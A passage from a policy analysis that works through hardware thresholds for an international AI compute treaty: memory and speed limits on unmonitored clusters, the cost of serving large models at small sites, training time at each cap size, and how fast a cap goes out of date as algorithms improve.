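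If each site has less memory, someone who wants to break the treaty by training one model across many unregistered sites has two poor options. One is to train a smaller model on far more text than suits its size, which wastes computation because each additional batch improves the model less. The other is to split a larger model between sites, which would then have to exchange intermediate results over slow internet connections.

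The next table shows how many chips an owner could keep outside monitoring before and after the change. The first two columns of numbers come from Rahman's data. Where memory is the tighter constraint, the new limit is 1,280 GB divided by the memory of one chip.

| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their memory | Most chips under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |
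| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |
| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 GB | 13 |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 7 | 1,344 GB | 6 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB | 17 |

The speed limit has to stay. If memory were the only test, an owner could keep 40 TPU v6e chips unmonitored because each has so little memory, and together they would have the speed of 37 H100s.

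MIRI and Rahman both estimate that the memory test would force an evader to use about five times as many sites. MIRI claims in its post that the test "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, but Rahman, in a paper published a month later, estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Neither explains the difference. The paper's figure is probably the better one to cite, because the post summarised the research before publication, Rahman updated his simulator during the project, and his figure is tied to a specific size of training run. The cost rises much less than the number of sites because each site holds fewer chips.

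Both estimates come from a computer model of training at a scale nobody has attempted. Rahman's main efficiency factors were extrapolated to far larger runs from experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The test also does not prevent the cheapest violation in Rahman's results. He estimates that two sites with 16 H100s each, costing about $1.6 million in total, could exceed the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. Each site would be exactly at the speed and memory limits, so neither would have to register.

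MIRI's amended definition also needs to specify which memory counts. The definition refers to "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that manufacturers stack beside the chip. Many graphics cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. Rahman assumes that GDDR does not count, and concludes that companies with large groups of graphics cards for film and animation would stay below the memory limit. If GDDR does count, some of them would exceed it. In either case, a large enough group would exceed the speed limit.

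### Five cases

Two eight-chip H100 servers have exactly 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB of memory. The definition applies only above those figures, so the owner does not have to register them. But one more AI chip anywhere in the building would take the total over the limit, even if it belonged to another department and was not connected to the servers. If the treaty counts adapted graphics cards as AI chips, a single designer's workstation could put the building over the limit. Drafters could prevent this by ignoring chips below a minimum speed, as long as an operator could not build a cluster out of the ignored chips.

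A server with eight Blackwell chips would exceed both limits. On Rahman's figures for the Blackwell rack, each chip has 2,250 TFLOP/s and 192 GB, so the server would have about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,536 GB. Rahman argues that the memory test would impose little burden because ordinary research machines and servers with 640 GB fall well below it. That is true of an H100 server, but a university department with an eight-chip Blackwell server would have to move it to a declared facility or remove two of its chips.

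Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would need to register, usually those with 17 or more chips. The 4,000 GB figure looks like a mistake, because he proposes a limit of 1,280 GB, and 4,000 GB is the memory of fifty A100s. The burden is small for owners of older hardware, but it will grow as they replace that hardware. Most of the burden comes from the speed limit, which covers the Blackwell server even without the memory test.

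One GB200 NVL72 rack has about 164 H100-equivalents of compute and 13,824 GB of memory, more than ten times each limit. Scher and colleagues list it as an example of a covered cluster. It is covered under any reading of the number format or the bandwidth clause, since all 72 chips are in one cabinet.

Many companies rent space in a shared data centre, where each tenant keeps its servers in a locked cage. Suppose two unrelated tenants in the same hall have 12 H100s each, with no link between their cages. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but the co-location clause applies regardless of ownership, so together they form a covered cluster of 24. Each could become subject to monitoring because of another tenant it doesn't know about.

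Counting each owner's chips separately would be fairer to the tenants but would invite evasion, because one company could rent several cages through subsidiaries and join them later with a short cable. The landlord is better placed to count because it controls the building and knows who rents space there. A treaty could require the landlord to declare the total number of chips in the hall. Inspectors could exempt small tenants after checking that their cages had no links to one another.

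Suppose one company keeps 12 H100s in each of two buildings 200 metres apart. If "physically co-located" means in the same building, the two groups are not co-located, but a cable of more than 25 Gbit/s between them would still make them one cluster of 24. With a slower cable, whether they count as one cluster would depend on whether the chips worked together, which the company could deny. The company might also have buried fibre with no equipment at either end. Technicians could bring that fibre into use quickly, so the treaty should count it at the speed it could support.

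A giant campus such as Meta's must register whether or not its buildings count as one cluster, because each building far exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Under a cap, however, the campus's legality depends on whether they count as one. The simplest solution is to treat all the land inside one perimeter as a single location, along with any other building the same operator has within a fixed distance. Inspectors could check both conditions on a map. The distance would be arbitrary, but an operator would know before building whether two sites counted as one.

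## Working out how many chips a serving site needs

A drafter can estimate the size of a serving site in four steps. First, they find how much memory the model's weights take up, and second, they add the memory that users' conversations need. This total determines the minimum number of chips that can run the model. Third, they check whether the chips can generate text fast enough for each user, and fourth, they work out the cost per token. Companies serve their models on far more chips than the minimum because of speed and cost.

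### Memory for the weights

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes each one takes, which is two at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half at 4 bits.

The table applies the calculation to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and to a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. It covers each model on sixteen H100s (1,280 GB of memory) and on a GB200 NVL72 rack (13,824 GB).

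| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Left on 16 H100s | Left on one rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion | 2 | 1,342 GB | Does not fit | 12,482 GB |
| 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 609 GB | 13,153 GB |
| 671 billion | 0.5 | 336 GB | 944 GB | 13,488 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 2 | 2,100 GB | Does not fit | 11,724 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1,050 GB | 230 GB | 12,774 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 0.5 | 525 GB | 755 GB | 13,299 GB |

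Whether either model runs on sixteen H100s depends on the number format, but on the rack the format hardly matters. Shorter formats lose some accuracy, though apparently not much. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, found that DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8 on an easy mathematics test. A harder test might show a larger loss.

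Many current models are bigger than DeepSeek-V3. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 176 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM 5.3 has 744 billion and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. At half a byte per parameter, they would take 372 GB and 800 GB of memory, so both would fit on sixteen H100s. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would take 1,400 GB, so it would not fit.

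Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, but that is an outside estimate.

The sum underestimates the real requirement. Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3 does not fit on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, even though the sum gives 1,400 GB for the model and the server has 1,536 GB. This is probably because developers keep some of the weights in longer formats and the serving software also needs memory.

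At the small end, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a 284-billion-parameter model on four older AMD accelerators with a total of 512 GB of memory. A single user got about 89 tokens a second, and 64 simultaneous users got about 21 each. By AMD's ratings, the four accelerators together equal about 1.5 H100-equivalents.

### Memory for conversations

As a model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and consults them each time it writes a new one. Serving software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache, because calculating them again for every new token would be far too slow. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer:

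cache = number of conversations × tokens in each × bytes per token

The bytes per token depend on the model's design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, each of which stores 576 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB, the figure that *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) also uses. The total is this small because the model compresses the keys and values. Without compression, a model with the same dimensions would need about 4 MB per token, 57 times as much.

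The next table shows how many conversations fit in the memory left over after storing the model's weights at one byte each. It assumes that the larger model also needs 70 KB per token. The two cases are a chat of 8,192 tokens, which is about the length of a long article, and an AI agent that writes software. vLLM (2026), a project that develops serving software, reports a median length of 142,000 tokens for requests in a set of recorded coding sessions.

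| Hardware | Model | Tokens in cache | Chats of 8,192 tokens | Agent sessions of 142,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 671 billion | 8.7 million | 1,058 | 61 |
| 16 H100s | 1.05 trillion | 3.3 million | 400 | 23 |
| One rack | 671 billion | 187 million | 22,800 | 1,318 |
| One rack | 1.05 trillion | 182 million | 22,200 | 1,280 |

The rack has 4.5 times as many chips as the small site but holds about 55 times as many conversations with the larger model. The weights take up most of a small site's memory, leaving little for users. If the serving software took another tenth of the memory, the sixteen H100s could hold only ten agent sessions with the larger model.

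Quilici and colleagues measured the same effect on newer hardware. A server with eight B200 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro had room for about 22 million tokens of cache. The B300 has 50% more memory, and a server with eight of them had room for 43 million tokens. The extra 768 GB therefore held 21 million tokens, so each token needs at most 37 KB, about half as much as with DeepSeek-V3.

Operators can also move idle conversations into a server's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper. In the B200 test, the accelerators' memory supplied 73% of the prompt tokens, and ordinary memory supplied nearly another 20%. This helps a small site, but it works well only when the ordinary memory is considerably larger than the cache on the chips.

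### Speed for each user

To generate one more token for each user, the chips have to read the weights they need and every user's cache from memory. This reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads 3.35 TB/s, so reading all of it takes about 24 milliseconds. If a site has filled its memory with weights and conversations, it can read through them at most about 42 times a second, which limits each user to about 42 tokens a second. The limit is the same for the B200, which has 192 GB and reads 8 TB/s. To go faster, an operator must serve fewer users at once, choose a model that reads only part of its cache, or use software that predicts several tokens at once.

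Forty-two tokens a second is probably enough for chat. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company serving DeepSeek-R1 offered around 35. Agents need to run faster, since a person may be waiting while the agent goes through dozens of steps. SemiAnalysis tests them at 50 to 200 tokens a second.

Real systems fall well short of the theoretical limit when they serve one user at a time. For GLM-5 at 8 bits, a B200 server has to read about 42 GB per token and can read 64 TB/s, which gives a limit of about 1,500 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports a best result of 114 tokens a second from ordinary serving software at 8 bits, and 340 from a program written specifically for single users. The server spends most of its time starting and coordinating thousands of small tasks. A drafter can use the memory calculation to rule out a site as too slow, but should test a site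 before concluding that it is fast enough.

### Why providers use more chips than the minimum

The cost per token is a chip's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it handles in an hour. SemiAnalysis's *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that each chip in a GB300 rack handles 8,047 tokens a second, counting prompt tokens, when each user gets 50 tokens a second. At 29 million tokens an hour and SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.31 per chip-hour for a large owner, a million tokens cost about 8 cents. On the older GB200 rack, they cost 11 cents, according to SemiAnalysis's *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*.

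Large batches lower the cost because the chips can read a weight once and use it for many users. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much this saves. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of the blocks of weights, called experts, in a layer. Most of its layers have 256 experts and send each token to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. Each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

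With one user, the chips read about 37 GB of weights to write a token. With 64 users, who each need different experts, they read roughly 87% of the model, or about 590 GB, which is 9 GB per user. With 1,000 users, they read all 671 GB, or 0.7 GB per user. The chips also read a cache of about 0.6 GB for each user, so the total read per token falls from nearly 38 GB with one user to about 1.3 GB with 1,000.

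Larger batches make every user wait longer. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

Spreading the experts over more chips, called expert parallelism, also reduces memory traffic. If 32 chips work as four separate servers, each with its own copy of DeepSeek-V3, each chip reads up to 84 GB per round. If they share one copy, each chip reads 21 GB and has more memory free for users, which allows larger batches.

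When a model's experts are spread across chips, the chips have to send every token to whichever chips hold its experts, and send the results back, in nearly every layer. Operators can spread a model over many eight-chip servers, but they lose part of the benefit because the links between servers are much slower than the links within them.

Most large providers also use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. Reading takes a lot of arithmetic because the chips process all of a prompt's tokens at once, while the speed of writing depends mostly on memory speed. When the same chips do both, a long prompt delays other users' answers. The two jobs also suit groups of different sizes. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) simulated 144 chips arranged as four groups of 36, two of 72, or one of 144. Larger groups wrote answers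 faster, but smaller groups were generally better for reading prompts.

Small sites have trouble balancing the servers that process prompts with those that generate answers. *SLO-Aware Compute Resource Allocation for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) tested a version of DeepSeek-V3 on servers with eight H200s, which are H100s with more memory. Three servers for prompts and three for answers handled 3.6 million tokens a minute at the required speed. A fourth server for answers raised this to nearly 5 million. The best ratio was therefore three prompt servers to four answer servers, which takes 56 chips. A site with two servers has to split them evenly, and on these figures its tokens would cost about 15% more.

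### DeepSeek's serving units

DeepSeek has published more about how it serves its models than most of its rivals. At the end of 2024, it ran DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for China. The technical report gives the smallest unit for reading prompts as 32 chips and the smallest for writing answers as 320. Each of the 320 chips held one expert from each layer. The 256 ordinary experts took up 256 chips, and the other 64 held the expert that every token uses and extra copies of the busiest ordinary experts. Together, the two units had 352 chips with about 28,000 GB of memory, to serve a model of 671 GB.

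Within months DeepSeek was using a smaller unit to generate answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a unit of 144 chips, each holding two ordinary experts and a copy of the shared expert. Each chip generated an average of 1,850 tokens a second. The unit that processed prompts still had 32 chips.

A site with one unit of each would have 176 chips, but it would be short of capacity for reading. The right proportion can be calculated from DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, which Wenxuecity (2025) reproduced. DeepSeek's services read 608 billion tokens that day and wrote 168 billion. A server could read about 73,700 tokens a second or write 14,800, so DeepSeek needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing. The total of 226 agrees with the company's reported average of 226.75. Those counts work out to between three and four prompt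 units for each answer unit, so a balanced site would need 240 to 272 chips.

Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek's whole service peaked at 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. Eight or nine sites of 240 to 272 chips could have served all of DeepSeek's users at that peak.

DeepSeek chose these group sizes because its servers held only eight chips each, so it had to spread the experts over a slower network. A current rack removes that constraint, and each of its chips has more than twice the memory of an H800, so one rack has room for a deployment that once took DeepSeek dozens of servers. Quilici and colleagues tested efficient arrangements for DeepSeek V4 Pro with as few as 28 and 40 chips, counting those used for both reading and writing.

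### Measurements on current racks

SemiAnalysis publishes costs for the same chips in eight-chip servers and in 72-chip racks, so we can estimate what a small site loses. NVIDIA sells the B200 and B300 in servers, and calls the rack versions GB200 and GB300. The chat results in the table come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, and use prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The agent results also come from SemiAnalysis, and use recorded coding sessions.

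| Traffic | Tokens a second per user | Servers, cost per million tokens | Racks, cost per million tokens | Servers relative to racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (B200, GB200) | 64 | $0.070 | $0.057 | 1.2 times |
| Chat (B200, GB200) | 111 | $0.260 | $0.085 | 3.1 times |
| Chat (B200, GB200) | 157 | $0.778 | $0.989 | 0.8 times |
| Agents (B300, GB300) | 70 | $0.037 | $0.009 | About 4 times |
| Agents (B300, GB300) | 111 | $0.073 | $0.028 | 2.6 times |
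| Agents (B300, GB300) | 151 | $0.121 | $0.179 | 0.7 times |

Racks outperform eight-chip servers at moderate speeds, when they can serve hundreds or thousands of people at once. The advantage disappears at very high speeds, because only a few people can share the chips and eight chips are enough to serve them. Patel and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2026. At 60 tokens a second per user, a chip in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a server, but at 130 it produced hardly any more. At 200 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $1.41 per million tokens for B300 servers and $2.10 for GB300 racks.

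A second benchmark, by the firm Artificial Analysis, supports the estimate of a roughly threefold advantage for the rack at moderate speeds. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a GB300 rack supported about 61,000 agents per megawatt, compared with 21,000 for a single B300 server.

Some results favor servers over racks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 54% more to run on GB300 racks than on B200 servers, for agents at 50 tokens a second. That is hard to reconcile with the fourfold advantage for racks at 70 tokens a second. Servers were also cheaper for MiniMax M3, a model with 428 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this to a lack of good code for spreading that model over many chips, and to the program that assigned requests to chips, which could not keep up.

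SemiAnalysis's cost calculations also have a problem. When a system uses separate groups of chips for prompts and answers, the site divides the output by the chips in only one group. It warns that this makes comparisons with undivided systems unreliable. The error probably favours racks, which use separate groups more often. Another possible error would favour servers, because some of their results may come from several servers on a fast network, and a server without one could do worse.

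The manufacturers disagree about which tests are fair. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* argues that NVIDIA picked a number format and prediction software that suited its own racks. With 8-bit numbers and no prediction of extra tokens, AMD says, its MI355X chips cost less per token than the GB300 rack at 60 tokens a second and above. NVIDIA claims that early tests of the Vera Rubin rack show up to 30 times the output per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agent traffic. Neither company is neutral, and NVIDIA's figure is a maximum, which is a poor guide to normal use.

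Software also changes the results from week to week. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that engineers raised the output of B200 servers from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in about six weeks without changing the hardware. A treaty that froze the set of models would give engineers years to adapt each one to small sites, which might shrink the penalty for using them.

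A reasonable estimate is that, at the speeds most people use, each token costs between 1.2 and 4 times as much at a site of 16 current chips as on a rack. The further gain from using several racks instead of one is probably small, and allowing up to 15% for it seems generous. The simulation of 144 chips suggests some improvement in generating output, but the efficient arrangements that Quilici and colleagues tested fit inside one rack.

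### What dispersal adds

A company with many small sites has other costs that a benchmark of one machine leaves out.

Every site needs some spare capacity because demand varies. If people start their sessions independently of one another, the number in progress varies by roughly its own square root. A site with sixteen B200s could hold about 240 long agent sessions with DeepSeek-V3, and would need about 13% of its capacity in reserve to cover all but unusual peaks. One rack would need between 5% and 6%, and four racks less than 3%. Agents increase the reserve needed because their requests come in bursts. vLLM reports that 44% of the recorded coding sessions started at least one subagent, a helper that works on part of the task, and those sessions typically started four.

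The daily cycle in demand causes a bigger loss of efficiency, but it affects sites of every size. DeepSeek's peak use was 23% above its average, and at night the company used the spare servers for research and training. In pods that can only serve models, the spare chips would have to do less urgent work or stand idle.

An operator could smooth out demand by sending each request to the least busy site, but it would often have to abandon the user's cache. In the coding sessions, more than 96% of each prompt repeated text that the model had already processed. If the next request goes to the same site, the chips have to process fewer than 6,000 new tokens out of 142,000, whereas chips at a different site have to process all of them, about 25 times as many.

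DeepSeek's figures allow an estimate of how many more servers ordinary chat would need without a cache. The cache supplied 342 billion of the 608 billion tokens that DeepSeek's services read that day. Without it, the company would have needed about 218 servers for reading instead of 95, and its total number of servers would have risen by about 54%. A provider with scattered sites would therefore do better to keep each user at one site and move people only when that site fails or fills up.

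Losing the cache can add a lot of work even inside one machine. Quilici and colleagues compared two ways of running MiniMax M3 on four chips of a GB200 rack. When each chip kept its own cache, long sessions often went to a chip that didn't hold their cache. In one test, the chips found only 29% of the prompt in their caches, when they could have found 96%. In another, they handled 40% fewer tokens than when they shared the work on every session, although the two arrangements also differed in other ways.

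Breakdowns also matter more at small sites. If a site's two servers share one copy of a model and either fails, the whole site stops. The company can keep a few spare sites for the whole network, so backup need not cost much, but the affected users lose their caches.

Staff add a larger share to the cost of a small site than a large one. At SemiAnalysis's hourly prices, sixteen B200s cost about $240,000 a year, a GB200 rack about $1.2 million, and four racks about $4.7 million. A technician who cost $100,000 a year would add about 40% to the cost of the sixteen B200s, 9% to that of the rack and 2% to that of the four racks. Nobody would employ a full-time technician for sixteen chips, so one person would have to look after perhaps ten sites and drive between them, which would make repairs take longer.

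Shan and colleagues put the power requirement of a B200 at about 2.17 kW, including cooling and other overheads, so 16 chips need about 35 kW, 72 need about 156 kW, and 288 need about 625 kW. Each of these loads is modest, but a company with hundreds of sites must arrange hundreds of electricity connections, and each site needs its own backup supply if the service has to keep running during power cuts.

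The table lists the main costs for B200-generation chips relative to a very large site. It assumes that operators keep users at one site, and it excludes buildings and electricity connections because their cost varies too much by location.

| Size of site | Less efficient use of chips | Reserve for busy moments | Technicians | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 1.2 to 4 times | 13% | 4%, shared by ten sites | 1.4 to 4.7 times |
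| 72 chips | Up to 15% more | 5% to 6% | 9% | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| 288 chips | None assumed | Under 3% | 2% | About 1.05 times |

Whether a provider could afford this depends on its prices. Patel and colleagues estimate that Crusoe, an American cloud company, paid at most $2.96 to produce a million tokens of output that it sold for $5.40. If it paid that maximum and its costs doubled, it would lose money at that price. DeepSeek calculated theoretical revenue of more than six times the cost of its chips, but it assumed that every user paid the full price of its most expensive model.

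A cap that applied to every provider would not put any of them at a competitive disadvantage. Costs would rise for all of them, and they would pass most of the increase on to customers. The danger is greater if some countries stay outside the treaty, because companies there could keep using whole racks and undercut the providers bound by the cap.

### Enough to run and enough to compete

A site needs between 8 and 36 H100-equivalents to run a large open-weight model. Eight H100s can hold DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits per parameter, with nearly half their memory left for users. Sixteen can hold a model of about a trillion parameters at 8 bits. The upper figure is for Kimi K3, which needs two B200 servers, or one server with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* suggests that older chips, such as H100s and H200s, would have to work in groups of 32 to serve the model quickly, using software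 that nobody has written yet.

A site needs one to four racks of 72 chips to compete with providers who face no limit. With GB200 chips, that is roughly 160 to 660 H100-equivalents. Most of the savings come with the first rack. DeepSeek's balanced unit of 240 to 272 chips also falls in this range, although it used older hardware and a different layout.

The 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example would be a little too few for DeepSeek's old layout, which used 144 chips just for writing answers. But about 56 of the newer Blackwell chips have the same computing power as those 128 H100s. That is more than the 28 or 40 chips that Quilici and colleagues used, so a rack partly filled with 56 Blackwell chips might compete quite well.

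Long contexts would raise both ranges. At 70 KB per token, a million-token conversation takes 70 GB, nearly all of an H100's memory. Sixteen H100s running the trillion-parameter model could hold only three such conversations at once. Developers are reducing the memory each token needs, as DeepSeek did between V3 and V4 Pro, but users' prompts have also been getting longer.

Agents mainly raise the number of chips a site needs to compete. A small site can run an agent, and may even be cheaper for serving a few users who want very fast answers. But it can hold only a few long sessions at once and handles bursts of requests poorly, so a company serving thousands of agents would want at least a full rack at each site.

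Serving video may take more sites than serving text, but not bigger ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used an open model in tests to generate five-second clips on servers with only two A100s each. A video request takes much more calculation than a text request, so a popular service would need many chips, but small groups of chips could each generate separate clips. The largest commercial video models may be too big for such small groups, and their developers have mostly not said how big they are.

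## Choosing the number and revising it

Serving sets the lower limit on a cluster cap: a site needs 8 to 36 H100-equivalents to run a large model, and roughly 160 to 660 to compete. Training sets the upper limit. A drafter can work out how much training one site could do by itself by multiplying four quantities:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. The table applies this rate to five possible caps and three sizes of training run. The smallest, 10^24 FLOP, is the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other two come from existing law. As Rahman notes, the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes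 reporting duties on developers who exceed 10^26 FLOP.

| Cap, in H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 64 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 15 months | 12.5 years | 125 years |
| 164 (one GB200 rack) | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6 months | 4.9 years | 49 years |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
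| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so training in 8 bits would take half as long. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10^24 operations in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues also assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and arrive at two years. Their draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer training in 8 bits would also reach the legal ceiling sooner.

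Newer chips gain even more speed from using lower-precision numbers. If the treaty measured cluster size by 16-bit speed, three Rubin chips would stay under a cap of 16 H100-equivalents, but at 8 bits and 50% utilisation they would perform 10^24 operations in just over 14 months.

A shortage of memory would not prevent this. Sixteen H100s can train a model of about 91 billion weights, which on Rahman's figures is close to the best size for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Memory matters more in longer runs. With 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to train a model of the same size on about ten times as much text as is best for it. Rahman estimates that the result would be only as good as a model of the best size trained with about half the computation.

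### How long a violator would wait

The hardest quantity to choose is the time. Rahman borrows a formula for the longest training run that makes sense:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

A developer who trains for too long will fall behind a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At current growth rates, the formula puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a treaty chips would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%, which raises the limit to 740 days. A treaty would make a slow illegal run more worthwhile because rivals would progress more slowly. But inspectors and informers would have longer to discover it, so many violators would probably prefer to finish sooner.

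Two years is therefore a cautious assumption. The next table gives the largest cap that would keep a single site below each training ceiling for that long.

| Training ceiling | Largest cap at 16 bits, 40% utilisation | Largest cap at 8 bits, 50% utilisation | What a site of that size could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 16 | Many large models, but at high cost |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 160 | Large models at a competitive cost, just |
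| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 1,600 | Large models at a competitive cost |

If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, no cap on cluster size can keep a single site below it and still let that site compete. A cap of 16 H100-equivalents would let companies serve many large models, but not Kimi K3, which needs about 36. A site with 36 could reach 10^24 FLOP in under eleven months at 8-bit precision. Raising the ceiling to 10^25 FLOP would nearly remove the conflict, although one GB200 rack would still reach it a couple of weeks before the end of the two years.

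Scher and colleagues avoid the conflict because their limit of 16 applies only to unmonitored clusters. A treaty that capped every site could use inspections in a similar way. At 8 bits and 50% utilisation, a GB200 rack needs 71 days to reach 10^24 operations. The treaty could therefore allow whole racks if inspectors could reliably tell every few weeks whether a rack was training a model, but yearly visits would be too infrequent to catch a violator in time.

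### Sixteen or sixty-four

In an online discussion of the draft, a reader argued that 16 H100s was too low a limit. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to complete one. Since these runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought a treaty could safely permit anything weaker. The reader wanted a single site to need about 50 years to match those runs, allowed for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and concluded that 64 H100s would be acceptable.

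The drafters replied that they had started from a ceiling of 10^24, and that this largely explained the disagreement. They also recommended using the 8-bit speed, which doubles what each chip can do.

The authors' limit of 16 H100s and the reader's limit of 64 are only a factor of four apart because the reader combined a much higher ceiling with a much longer delay. If the authors kept their two-year delay but adopted a ceiling of 5 × 10^26, their limit would rise to about 8,000 H100s. If the reader kept the 50-year delay but adopted a ceiling of 10^24, the limit would fall to about an eighth of one H100.

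A drafter therefore has to settle the ceiling first. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends 10^24 FLOP mainly by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. Researchers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they cannot reliably infer from that what the model will be able to do. Their forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI adds that AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so existing models may already be close to dangerous. It accepts that 10^24 is also a gamble, because a developer might be able to build superintelligence with less.

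The reader's argument is reasonable for existing models, since people can see what they do. It is much weaker for new models, because a developer with better methods could get a more dangerous model from the same amount of computation. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small for 50 years, since developers would use it up in about two years at the rate of progress the draft assumes.

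MIRI's ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, so governments would have to accept a far stricter limit than any they have written into law. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, but it gave this problem little weight when choosing the ceiling.

### Why the number ages

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A cap would have to fall just as fast to keep giving the same protection. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would shrink to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one before the end of the third.

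The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates a sixfold fall each year, but the result ranges from no fall to fiftyfold depending on which family of models is used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that any developer had used to reach a given test score. Its median estimate is sixteenfold and its weighted average is sixtyfold. Its forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

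Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this work and estimates about 10 times, with a likely range of 2 to 50. Some recent sources still give lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between 3 and 4 times.

The table shows how quickly each rate would reduce a cap of 16 H100-equivalents to a single one.

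| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Where the figure comes from | Time for the cap to fall from 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 6.8 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 19 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 14 months |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation | 11 months |
| 60 times | MIRI's highest estimate | 8 months |

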